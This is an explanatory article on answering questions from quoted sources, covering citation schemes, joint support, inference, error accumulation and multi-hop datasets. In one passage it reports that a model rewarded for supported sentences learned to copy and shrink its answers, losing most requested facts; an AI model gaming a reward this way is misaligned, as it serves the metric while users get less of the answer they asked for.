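# Answering questions that no single quotation supports: synthesis, inference and citation in language models

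## What quote-only answering permits and leaves out

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers by predicting text one fragment at a time. They write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot recognize an invented statement (a "hallucination") by its wording. One common remedy, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to give the model documents along with the question, often pages that a search engine has just found, and ask for an answer based on them. This reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them, because the model still writes every sentence itself and may add to or distort what the documents say.

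In quote-only answering, the system may assert only what a quoted passage from a source states. A *span* is a continuous stretch of source text that someone can quote word for word. A *citation* links a sentence in the answer to a source, or to a particular span in it. Evidence *supports* a statement when a reader can truthfully say "according to this evidence, the statement holds". Researchers have also defined this relation formally.

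The quote-only rule excludes any answer that nobody has written down. It therefore rules out comparing the figures in two annual reports or pointing out that both omit an expected topic, though someone reading the reports would do either without feeling that they had gone beyond the documents.

### Why designers ask for quotations

A program can check a quotation by searching the source for the same string of characters, which is fast and requires no judgment about meaning. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) used this kind of check to train models to reproduce text from Wikipedia. Their program tests whether each run of 25 characters in an answer occurs in Wikipedia. A reader who trusts Wikipedia has less to verify by hand when more of the answer passes the test.

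Models also misreport a source less often when they quote it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of model answers into those that mostly repeat the source passages and those that the model wrote itself. In a set of answers with human labels, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the self-written sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. In answers from four small open models, an automatic checker found that self-written sentences lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the set of questions.

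This result is almost trivial, since a sentence that repeats the source can hardly disagree with it. A copied sentence is as reliable as the text it came from, but it doesn't show whether the model can support what it writes itself. Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, with a reward for the share of its sentences that the passages support. The model learned to copy, and the copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8% while its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Nearly every sentence now had support, according to the checker, but the answers contained only 27.6% of the facts that the questions called for, down from 45.5%.

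A quotation makes an answer quick to check only if it is accurate, and models copy less exactly than one would expect. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and program code, as well as random strings of characters. Three small open models reproduced 51.9% of them exactly, on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the test, scored 56% on the contracts. Some errors occurred in the middle of a passage (one model changed "IPv" to "Ipv"), and others came from stopping too early or too late. The scoring was strict, since one wrong character counted as a failure and the contract task also required a particular output format. Even so, a system meant to provide exact quotations should probably not rely on the model to reproduce the text.

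Many designers therefore don't let the model write out quotations itself. In Invetech's *Deterministic Quoting*, a 2024 design from a company that develops medical devices, the model identifies a passage by a reference label. An ordinary database lookup then fetches the text and displays it in a blue box. In a small test with ChatGPT 4 on 60 questions, everything in the boxes matched the source. But in 8% of cases the quotation was irrelevant to the question, and in 2% the model's commentary outside the boxes contained hallucinations.

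A string search can't catch either of those errors, because it shows where words came from but not whether they bear on the claim. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) explicitly separates the two questions. Its "grounding rate" is the percentage of a model's evidence spans that occur word for word in the source narrative, so a model could get a perfect score even if none of those spans supported its conclusion.

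### GopherCite: one answer, one quotation

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind that DeepMind researchers built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives Gopher the resulting pages. Gopher writes a short answer in its own words, then the title of a page, then a quotation from that page. Between the markers that open and close the quotation, the software permits only text that occurs in the page. Without this constraint, and after a first round of training, the model's quotations were exact about 75% of the time. Gopher produces several such candidates, up to 64 in the main tests, and a second model, trained on about 33,000 human comparisons, picks the best one.

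For example, when asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated, GopherCite answered western Asia. It quoted a sentence from a history of goats that said people domesticated them from the wild bezoar ibex in western Asia. The reader can check that one sentence, whereas a bare link would require searching a whole page. GopherCite was designed to quote its sources largely to make checking easier, both for users and for the paid raters whose judgments trained the system.

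The raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it. Under their instructions, an answer was supported only if the evidence alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 but quoted lines that contain no date, and its answer counted as plausible but unsupported.

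GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 short factual questions, and on 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When it could decline the roughly 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. These results are for a 2022 model on filtered sets of questions, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Most of the limitations that Menick and colleagues list still apply, because they come from the format and a stronger model does not remove them.

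GopherCite's central limitation is that it supports each answer with a single quotation. "Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes", the paper that introduced GopherCite, says that some claims need several pieces of evidence, "an argument for why the claim follows from evidence", or both. Other claims follow from the sources although no short passage states them. One example is the negative claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take quotations covering every president's occupations to support. Another is the statistical claim that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". For negative claims, the paper suggests a debate in which a second system looks for a counterexample and the claim stands if it finds none. It says statistical claims would probably need a stronger method, which it does not provide.

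An answer can also be supported by a quotation and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and the raters judged the answer to be supported. Menick and colleagues see the deeper problem in the format itself, rather than in the raters or the model. If the search finds no page stating that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a truthful system has nothing to quote, so the requirement to quote favors the false answer. They suggest also letting the model argue from common sense, which would loosen that requirement.

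### Three versions of the rule

Designers apply the rule with varying strictness. The strictest version is *one span per answer*, where a single quotation must support the whole answer. GopherCite follows this version, although it phrases the answer in its own words.

A second version lets the system quote several relevant passages but leaves any conclusion to the reader. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hospital guidelines in the United Kingdom. The model receives a guideline with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that bear on the question, and a program prints those lines. Three clinicians reviewed the answers to 96 questions about acute care, for which the open model gpt-oss-120b selected the lines. They rated 95.8% of the answers as relevant or very relevant and found no major omissions.

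Those are good results for questions like "Which blood tests are essential on admission?", where the guideline contains the answer and the wording matters. But the answers were long. The researchers told the model to include a line when in doubt, and its answers averaged 109 words, against 39 in the reference answers. When they asked for the smallest safe set of sentences instead, 16.7% of answers had major omissions. Ive and colleagues note that some clinical questions require combining information from several sections, or adapting conditional instructions to a particular patient. A list of lines can give a doctor the relevant information, but the doctor still has to combine it.

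Selecting the right passages is not easy either. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers researchers' queries using only passages quoted from computational linguistics papers. Every word it returns is genuine, but some may be irrelevant. They compared its choices with passages they had marked by hand. On a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and superfluous words, their best model reached 53.6, and the best general-purpose language model they tried reached 48.7. The test had only 20 queries, and they acknowledge that the marking was difficult and partly subjective, so some of the shortfall may reflect reasonable disagreement about what is relevant.

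In the loosest version, *several quotes plus a conclusion*, the system shows its passages and states in its own words the conclusion it draws from them. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) calls this kind of text an "entailed" generation, which may reword, shorten and logically transform the content of the cited quotations. A "quoted" generation adds words of its own only sparingly, to make the quotations read smoothly. The paper also measures how much usefulness answers lose when they stick to quotations.

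A commercial example is Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature of its Claude models. It splits plain-text documents into sentences. Claude then writes its answer freely, and each claim can carry a list of passages with their exact positions in the source. Because software extracts the quoted text from the document, Anthropic has described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". The guarantee covers only the pointers, so readers still have to judge whether Claude's claims follow from the cited passages.

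That judgment depends on getting the right passages, which small models, at least, have trouble doing. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) required a document name and an exact quotation after every claim. The open model Qwen3-8B answered questions from experts in 32 fields, with software forcing its quotations to be exact. It scored 65.8 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 27.2 for quoting the right passages. The second figure is probably somewhat too low, since a passage other than the marked one can sometimes support a claim equally well, but the gap is wide.

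It is debatable whether an answer that combines several quotes with a conclusion still counts as quote-only. Read literally, the rule forbids the conclusion unless a source states it. A looser version allows the conclusion but still requires that the reader can see all the evidence. This version adds an *inference step*, a move from stated evidence to a conclusion that the evidence does not state, and no program can check that step by searching for a string.

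### The library documents

A small invented example shows where the versions part ways. Suppose a system has the following documents about the public libraries of one county:

- A library's annual reports, which give 48,000 visits in 2024 and 54,000 in 2025. One of the reports also names the library's director.
- A staff profile of the same woman, according to which she trained as a civil engineer.
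- Council minutes for January to June 2025 only. The word "closure" and the subject itself appear nowhere in them.
- Branch figures, which show that visits rose at four of the county's five branches.

Plenty of questions cause no difficulty here. "How many visits did the library have in 2025?" has its answer in one span, and even the strictest version of the rule can deliver it. These four are different:

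1. *What did the director train as?* This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires linking facts from two or more passages in a chain.
2. *By what percentage did visits rise?* This stands for questions that need arithmetic on numbers in the sources.
3. *Did the council discuss closure in 2025?* This stands for questions about absence. They turn on source scope: the period, population or collection that a source covers, and whether it covers it completely.
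4. *Are the county's libraries growing?* This asks for a generalization from several pieces of evidence, and it also depends on what one means by "growing".

A system allowed to quote only one span per answer has to decline all four questions. If it can quote several spans but not state a conclusion, it can provide the two passages about the director, or the two visit totals, and most readers will be able to work out the answer. The closure question is harder because the answer depends on something the minutes leave out, so there is no sentence to quote.

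## Theory: when several quotations support a conclusion

The library's annual reports give 48,000 and 54,000 visits, but neither states that visits rose by 12.5%. Whether the two reports together support that statement depends on the definition of support.

The "according to this evidence" test comes from Rashkin and colleagues (2022). The raters in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* learned to apply it to answers with citations. The paper also interprets each quotation in the context of its source, so a bare "54,000 visits" counts as the figure for 2025 if it comes from that year's report.

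A false statement can pass, like the one about Red Bull. A simple inference can also pass, because most readers would agree that, according to the two annual reports, visits rose by 12.5%.

It is less clear how much background knowledge the reader may add. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, imagine a source that reads "The cat sat on the mat" and a user who asks whether an animal sat on the mat. Answering "yes" relies on the uncontroversial assumption that a cat is an animal, which the source does not state. But a doctor reading a hospital guideline will add premises that a patient would not think of, and the test does not specify whose knowledge counts.

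### Four kinds of sentence

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* makes this relation more exact with the following notation. An answer consists of sentences u₁, u₂ and so on, and each sentence uᵢ has a set Qᵢ of quotations from known sources. The set is empty for a sentence like "Great question!" The notation Q ⇒ u means that the quotations *entail* the sentence, so they cannot all be true while the sentence is false. Q ⇔ u means that the quotations and the sentence convey the same information. The examples in this table all cite the two annual reports.

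| Kind of sentence | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and u contains every quotation word for word | The library had "48,000 visits" in 2024 and "54,000 visits" in 2025. |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | People visited the library 48,000 times in 2024 and 54,000 times the year after. |
| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | Visits rose by 12.5%. |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u, which may also contain uncited ones | Visits rose by 12.5% because the library opened on Sundays. |

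A paraphrase cannot drop information or skip steps of reasoning, so the reader still has to do the arithmetic. An entailed sentence can do both, so it can answer the question about percentages. The abstractive sentence goes further and gives a cause that is not in the reports.

### Joint support and minimal sets

Because Q is a set, several quotations can entail a sentence that none of them entails alone, which is called *joint support*. One example in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* is the sentence "Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km". Both of the pages it cites are needed to support it, since one, from NASA, calls Jupiter's moon Ganymede the largest moon in the solar system, and the other gives the diameter.

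Another example in the paper lacks a quotation it needs, probably by accident. The question is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The sample answer is no, because the Argentine Enrique Dawi directed *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and a British filmmaker directed *Joy Division*. Of its three citations, two concern the British film, and the third describes *La Vuelta* as an Argentine film that Dawi directed. But an Argentine film can have a foreign director. The answer doesn't cite an available fourth quotation that describes Dawi himself as Argentine.

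Checking the citations one at a time would miss this gap. All three count toward *citation precision*, the share of citations that support at least one claim in the sentence they accompany. The gap instead lowers *citation coverage*, the share of sentences whose citations together support everything the sentence claims.

Derived figures cause the opposite problem. The two annual reports together prove "Visits rose by 12.5%", but neither supports any part of it alone, so a literal reading of citation precision counts both citations as bad. Checking citations one at a time can therefore accept an answer with a gap in its evidence and reject one whose evidence is complete. Coverage gives the right result in both cases, but the rater has to consider all the evidence together.

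A set of quotations can also be larger than necessary. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a minimal group as one that fully supports the claim, contains nothing redundant and has as few pieces as possible. A claim can have several such groups. If a newspaper also reported the 54,000 visits, the 2024 report would form one minimal group with the 2025 report and another with the newspaper.

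To find these groups, Li and colleagues ask a language model, Google's PaLM 2, whether each piece of evidence supports the claim fully, partially or not at all. Their program drops the pieces that the model judges not to support the claim, then combines the partially supporting ones into pairs and larger groups until a group supports the whole claim. This suits sentences like the one about Ganymede, where each quotation covers a part. The method would also work for the library figures if the model counted each report as partial support. A stricter model would not, because 48,000 visits in 2024 entails no part of a 12.5% rise, and the program would then discard both reports before trying them together. Li and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition of partial support, and it was the hardest label for the models to predict.

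On claims from Wikipedia, 64% of the groups that the program ranked first exactly matched a group that a human annotator had marked, compared with 46% when PaLM 2 named the group directly. On biomedical claims, the figures were 59% and 24%. Some of the mismatches may also be valid, because annotators tend to mark more evidence than necessary and seldom find every valid group.

Li and colleagues also prove that the search problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. *MiniVer-V* (2026), a test set of 195 claims about short videos, illustrates the difficulty. Each claim comes with an average of 28.3 pieces of evidence. Annotators needed 3.74 pieces on average for a minimal set, and a single piece was enough for only 16.4% of the claims. There are more than 24,000 ways to choose up to four pieces out of 28. A computer can list them quickly, but having a language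 model judge each one would take a lot of computation.

### Deduction, induction and unstated premises

A deductive argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) contrasts deduction with induction, where true premises make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The standard example of induction is someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white.

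The same distinction applies to the branch figures in the library example. If visits rose at four of five branches, it follows deductively that visits rose at most branches. An increase in total visits to the county's libraries may be a reasonable guess, but it does not follow deductively, because the fifth branch could have lost more visits than the other four gained.

Many other steps would be deductions if the sources contained one more premise. We can deduce that the director trained as a civil engineer if the annual report and the staff profile describe the same woman. They do in the invented example, but a real system may have only a shared name as evidence. The answer about the two films assumes that neither director has a second nationality. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of a quarterly report and the question "Is Acme doing well?" The report may contain revenue figures and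 phrases like "strong performance", but whoever answers must decide what counts as doing well.

Whether an argument counts as induction or as deduction with an unstated premise depends partly on which premises we write down. The argument about swans becomes deductively valid if we add the premise "if the first thousand swans are white, then all swans are". The doubt remains, but it now attaches to a premise that readers can see and dispute, which is a good reason for a system to state its assumptions.

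Sarkar and colleagues point out that almost any inference can be described as needing a tacit premise. Even the sentence about Ganymede assumes that Jupiter's other moons are in the solar system. An answer that listed every such premise would make the important one hard to find. A sensible compromise might be to state a premise only when an informed reader could reject it, which would include the assumption about nationality and leave out the one about cats. Sarkar and colleagues leave open how many kinds of support a practical scheme should distinguish, and other researchers have since trained models to label some of them.

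### What a quotation cannot supply

Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), offers a way to locate the missing piece. When someone makes a *claim*, a challenger can ask "What have you got to go on?" The answer consists of facts, which Toulmin calls *data*. A challenger who accepts those facts can still ask "How do you get there?" The answer to this second question is a *warrant*, a general statement that permits the step from data of this kind to a claim of this kind. In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

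Quotations are good at supplying data, but more of them won't show how the data support the conclusion. A second record of Harry's birth would have no more bearing on his nationality than the first. An unstated premise is often a warrant that everyone involved took for granted.

Some warrants appear in print. A system could cite Harry's birth record together with the nationality law, and Toulmin accepts that the same sentence can convey a fact in one setting and authorize an inference in another. A designer might therefore try to save the quote-only rule by requiring a quotation for every warrant, which would help in law and medicine, where people write their rules down. But somebody would still have to choose the right qualifier and decide whether the case at hand is an exception, because warrants differ in strength. In Toulmin's examples, red hair is necessarily not black, but a Swede is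 only "almost certainly" not a Roman Catholic.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) presents a deeper obstacle in a comic dialogue. Achilles has two premises, A and B, about the sides of a triangle, and a conclusion, Z, that follows from them. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the statement "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles asks it to accept that statement too, and writes it in his notebook as C. The Tortoise agrees, then asks why it should now accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. That is another statement, so he writes it down as D. Some months later, the notebook holds a thousand and one steps and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

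Carroll's dialogue drew no response in his lifetime but is now a classic of the philosophy of logic, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to it, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017). The regress applies directly to a strict quote-only system. Suppose the system quotes the annual report and the staff profile, and a checker objects that neither states what the director trained as. The system then quotes a logic textbook's rule that whatever is true of a person is true of her under any description. None of the three quotations states the conclusion, and adding a fourth would not help, because a reader or a program still has to infer the conclusion from the premises.

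The regress rules out only a system that reaches new conclusions without requiring the reader to trust any step. Quoting the nationality law is still useful, because it replaces a step that many readers would question with one that almost nobody would. Designers can also build some steps into software, such as dividing 54,000 by 48,000, but the reader then has to trust the program that performs them.

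### How doubt accumulates

Doubt about the premises of a valid deduction carries over to its conclusion. The uncertainty of a statement is one minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the basic theorem that in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is never more than the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

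If a conclusion follows from four premises that are each 95% likely to be true, its probability is at least 0.80 however the errors are related, because the four uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.20. If the errors are independent, all four premises are true with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If the errors always occur together, perhaps because all four premises come from a report that is either right or wrong throughout, that probability is 0.95. The conclusion's probability may be somewhat higher than any of these figures, since it can be true even when a premise is false.

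The table gives the guaranteed minimum and the figure for independent errors, for arguments that need every one of their premises.

| Premises | 95% each, guaranteed | 95% each, independent | 99% each, guaranteed | 99% each, independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
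| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.37 |

Ernest Adams and Howard Levine (1975) find the top rows fairly reassuring because people who reason from two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach very improbable conclusions. The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero when the number of necessary premises reaches one divided by the uncertainty of each, which is 20 premises if each is 95% probable and 100 if each is 99% probable.

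These figures cover only the premises that someone has counted. If the quotations are flawless but there is a 10% chance that the report and the profile refer to different women, the answer about the director is guaranteed a probability of at least 0.90, and better quotations will not raise that bound. If the argument includes an inductive step, the theorem gives no guarantee until someone adds the missing premise and estimates its probability.

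A refined version of the theorem accounts for redundant evidence by weighting the premises. A premise that the conclusion doesn't need has no weight, and two premises count half each if either would be enough. Suppose the annual report and a newspaper both give the figure of 54,000, and each is 95% reliable. Together they contribute an uncertainty of 5%, the same as one source would, because the newspaper may have copied its number from the report. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. A minimal set of evidence would include only one of the two, which makes the answer quicker to check but can leave out good evidence for it.

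Philosophers have debated a related puzzle, the *preface paradox*, since 1965. An author believes every statement in her new book. She has also found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs seems rational, yet they cannot all be true. The paradox depends on the principle that anyone who rationally believes A and rationally believes B should also believe "A and B". That principle is doubtful for long lists because the chance of at least one error grows with each statement. If a book contains 300 statements and each is 99% likely to be true, it will contain three errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is about 5%.

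As with the book, a reader can check each sentence of a long cited answer and find good support for it, yet still not be justified in assuming that the whole answer is free of errors. A mistake in a list of separate facts affects only that fact, but when each step is a premise for the next, one mistake leaves the final conclusion unsupported, even if it happens to be true. The steps in a long chain therefore need to be far more reliable than those in a short one, unless there is independent evidence for some result along the way.

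Theory can settle what counts as support. It can show that the two annual reports support the figure of 12.5%, and that council minutes that stop in June cannot rule out a discussion of closure in the autumn. It can't predict how often a model will cite both reports, or how often a reader will notice where the minutes stop. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that a study would be needed even to find out whether trained annotators can reliably tell a deduction from an inference with a hidden assumption.

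## Annotated datasets: how often one quotation is not enough

Builders of test sets for fact-checking and question answering often have annotators mark the passages that establish each answer. Counting those marks gives a rough upper limit on *answer coverage*, the share of questions a system can answer under a given rule. Published figures for the share of items that need more than one passage range from about 17% to 56%. Much of that variation comes from who wrote the questions and what instructions they had.

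### Claims about Wikipedia

For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), 50 annotators wrote 185,445 short claims and checked them against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Supporting it takes two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's rank. Of the claims, 16.82% needed several sentences in combination, and 12.15% needed sentences from several pages.

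The denominator seems to be all the claims, including 48,971 that have no evidence because the annotators could neither support nor refute them from Wikipedia. Without those, the shares would be about 23% and 17%.

Even the higher figures are probably too low for ordinary writing, because Thorne and colleagues asked for claims that contained a single piece of information. Annotators could also use a page's title to work out who a sentence was about, without recording the title as evidence. But the annotators also missed some evidence, which could make the figures too high. For a sample of claims, they had found only 72% of the evidence that experts found by searching all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit. Some claims that seem to need two sentences may therefore have a single sufficient one that nobody marked.

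The count also depends on how strictly annotators treat unstated premises. FEVER annotators were not supposed to treat a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer as refuting the claim that she is Canadian, since she could hold both citizenships. Under a looser rule, that one sentence would be enough to refute the claim.

### Questions from readers of research papers

The questions in the QASPER dataset are closer to what people actually want to know. For *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) recruited 25 students and freelancers who regularly read papers on language processing. These readers saw only a paper's title and abstract, then wrote down what they wanted to find out from the rest. They wrote 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers, and could not tailor a question to a particular passage because they had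 not seen the full text. A separate group of 51 people then answered the questions and marked the smallest set of paragraphs, tables and figures that contained each answer.

Among answers that relied on text alone, 55.5% needed more than one paragraph. The paper's introduction gives this figure as a share of all questions, but its later analysis limits it to text-only answers. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) recounted and found that 43.9% of 4,303 questions needed more than one paragraph, after excluding those that were unanswerable, had no evidence or had only numeric answers. It's safest to treat the two figures as a range, because one is a share of answers and the other a share of questions, and they exclude different items.

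A question can need several paragraphs without needing an inference. "What datasets do they use?" can require three quotations because a paper names its datasets in three places, and each quotation supports its own item on the list. Another question, about a paper's baselines, does need an inference, because the reader has to combine the fact that the dataset supplies its documents already ranked with the fact that the baselines choose from those documents. Counting paragraphs does not distinguish these two questions, and it misses inferences whose premises are all in the same paragraph.

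*Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) breaks QASPER's 7,993 answers down into 4,142 that annotators copied from the paper, 1,931 that they wrote in their own words, 1,110 that were "yes" or "no", and 810 that marked the question as unanswerable. Without the last group, 42% of the answers were not copied from the paper. That figure overstates the need for inference, since a "yes" may follow from one clear sentence. But Dasigi and colleagues found that 3.0% of the answerable cases had the answer "no" because the paper never mentioned the thing in question, so, as with the library closure, there was nothing to quote.

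These are experts asking about technical documents. For the general public, GopherCite's success rates give an indirect upper limit. By its raters' standard, at most a fifth of the short factual questions and a third of the Reddit questions needed more than one quotation. However, the researchers had filtered both sets of questions, and the raters accepted any plausible answer, even if a fuller one might have needed more evidence.

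### Counting links between sentences

Other datasets annotate the sentences of long answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, present one called ReFInE, which links each answer sentence to the source sentences behind it. Each link has one of three labels: *quotation* for copied wording, *compression* for a summary, or *inference* for a conclusion that the source implies. A chart in the paper gives the mix for each part of the dataset, and its segments add up as follows, in percent of the whole:

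| Part of ReFInE | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First training stage | 34.88 | 7.93 | 12.59 |
| Second training stage | 11.09 | 4.81 | 7.32 |
| Evaluation | 13.47 | 3.16 | 4.76 |
| Total | 59.44 | 15.90 | 24.67 |

About a quarter of the instances in Wei and colleagues' chart involve inference, but these instances are almost certainly links, not answers. The chart's three parts total 22,634 instances, which is close to the 22,138 links in their other statistics and far more than the 11,467 annotated sentences or the roughly 2,900 answers those statistics imply. Roughly 5,500 links would then involve inference. If each belonged to a different sentence, almost half of the sentences would involve inference, and if each such sentence had two, about a quarter would. The share of inference also varies within the dataset, from 22% in the evaluation part to 32%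 in the second training stage.

The number of links also doesn't show how many quotations a sentence needs. Sentences have about two links on average, but sometimes the second source only repeats the first. In one example, a sentence about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter links to two source sentences that both give the price as $44 billion.

The labels also contain mistakes, although experts checked them. One of the paper's examples of inference is an answer that credits five footballers with eleven Premier League hat-tricks each. The cited source lists eleven each for Alan Shearer and Sergio Agüero, nine for Robbie Fowler, and eight each for Thierry Henry and Michael Owen.

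### Datasets that need several passages by design

The best-known multi-hop datasets can't be used to estimate how common multi-hop questions are, because they were designed to contain only such questions.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia. Crowd workers saw several articles together and wrote questions that required combining them (*KGCaRe*, 2026). *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes how the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA were generated from templates and from Wikidata, a database of facts. Some of the dataset's 192,606 questions rely on one of 28 logical rules. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example that a father's father is a paternal grandfather.

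Even in HotpotQA, many questions turned out not to require both of their supporting paragraphs. The standard test gives a model ten paragraphs, including the two that are supposed to be necessary. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that reads each paragraph separately and so can't combine them. It scored 67 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 70 for the best competing systems. On 200 questions, graduate students scored 87 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82 when one of the two supposedly necessary paragraphs was missing.

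To find out why, Min and colleagues examined 100 "bridge" questions, in which one passage identifies the person or thing that the other describes. Only 27 required both passages. In 35, the other paragraphs were weak decoys. For instance, one question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held one. Another 26 contained a description that the reader could ignore, 8 asked for only a single fact, and 4 had faulty answers.

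About 62 of the 100 questions need two quotations to support the answer, even though only 27 need two passages to find it. So for a quote-only system, it isn't right to conclude, as people often do, that most of HotpotQA isn't really multi-hop. The other 35 questions are the ones with weak decoys, where a reader can guess the answer from one passage but needs a second quotation to support it. For example, a passage about an actress's government post lets a reader guess the answer, but it doesn't show that she played Corliss Archer.

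The other type of question in HotpotQA asks for a comparison, such as which of two writers was born first. Using automatic rules, Min and colleagues classified 45% of these as requiring both passages, 36% as possibly requiring both and 17% as answerable from one. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that bridge questions make up about 80% of the dataset. Together, these figures suggest that a reader needs both passages to find the answer for roughly a third of HotpotQA questions, and to support the answer for roughly 60%. Both estimates rest largely on the 100 bridge questions, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points.

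A model that can combine passages may still answer without combining them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tested this by removing each of the two necessary passages in turn and keeping the answer the model was more confident in. XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 72 on HotpotQA, and only about 18 of those points depended on having the passages together.

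### How MuSiQue blocks the shortcut

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent the problem in their next dataset, *MuSiQue*. They took single-fact questions from five existing datasets and paired two questions when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be combined with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to form "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

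The main filter removes the linking name from the second question. A trained model then tries to answer what is left ("Who succeeded ___?") from the correct paragraph and nine decoys. If the model does well, answering the first question is unnecessary, and the filter discards the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed. Another filter removes first questions that a model can answer without any paragraph, and 74.5% of the first questions passed it.

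The researchers joined the surviving pairs into chains of two to four steps and had crowd workers phrase the final questions, 24,814 in all. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, some necessary and the rest decoys. The decoys contain answers to other questions, which makes them harder to dismiss. The training questions share no single-fact question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions, so a model can't succeed by remembering them. Each question also has an unanswerable version, for which the paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps.

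The filters made MuSiQue much harder to answer from a single paragraph. A model that could use only one paragraph scored 32.0 on it, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue without the filter on linked questions, and 85.1 with an ordinary random split between training and test questions. Some shortcuts remain. When Trivedi and colleagues reran the main filter on the finished validation questions, using models trained on the new data, 21% of the second questions failed it. Those models date from 2021, and a current model probably already knows many of these Wikipedia facts.

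Longer chains also leave more room for gaps in the evidence. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b to extract facts from each question's supporting passages, then looked for an unbroken path to the answer. They found none for 3% of HotpotQA's validation questions, 7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's and 14% of MuSiQue's. The search may have missed some paths, but where no path exists, a careful quote-only system would decline to answer and lose a point.

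MuSiQue is therefore better for testing whether a model cites every step of a chain than for estimating how often people ask such questions. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) used it to test citation in this way.

### A range for each version of the rule

None of these datasets is a sample of what people ask chatbots or search engines, so they don't provide a representative estimate for any version of the rule, but they do provide rough ranges for particular kinds of question.

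With *one span per answer*, a system would fail on about 17% to 23% of simple claims like those in FEVER and 44% to 56% of expert questions like those in QASPER. I would not average these ranges. The failure rate should be near or below the lower range for a service that answers short factual questions, and near the upper range for one that answers questions about long technical documents.

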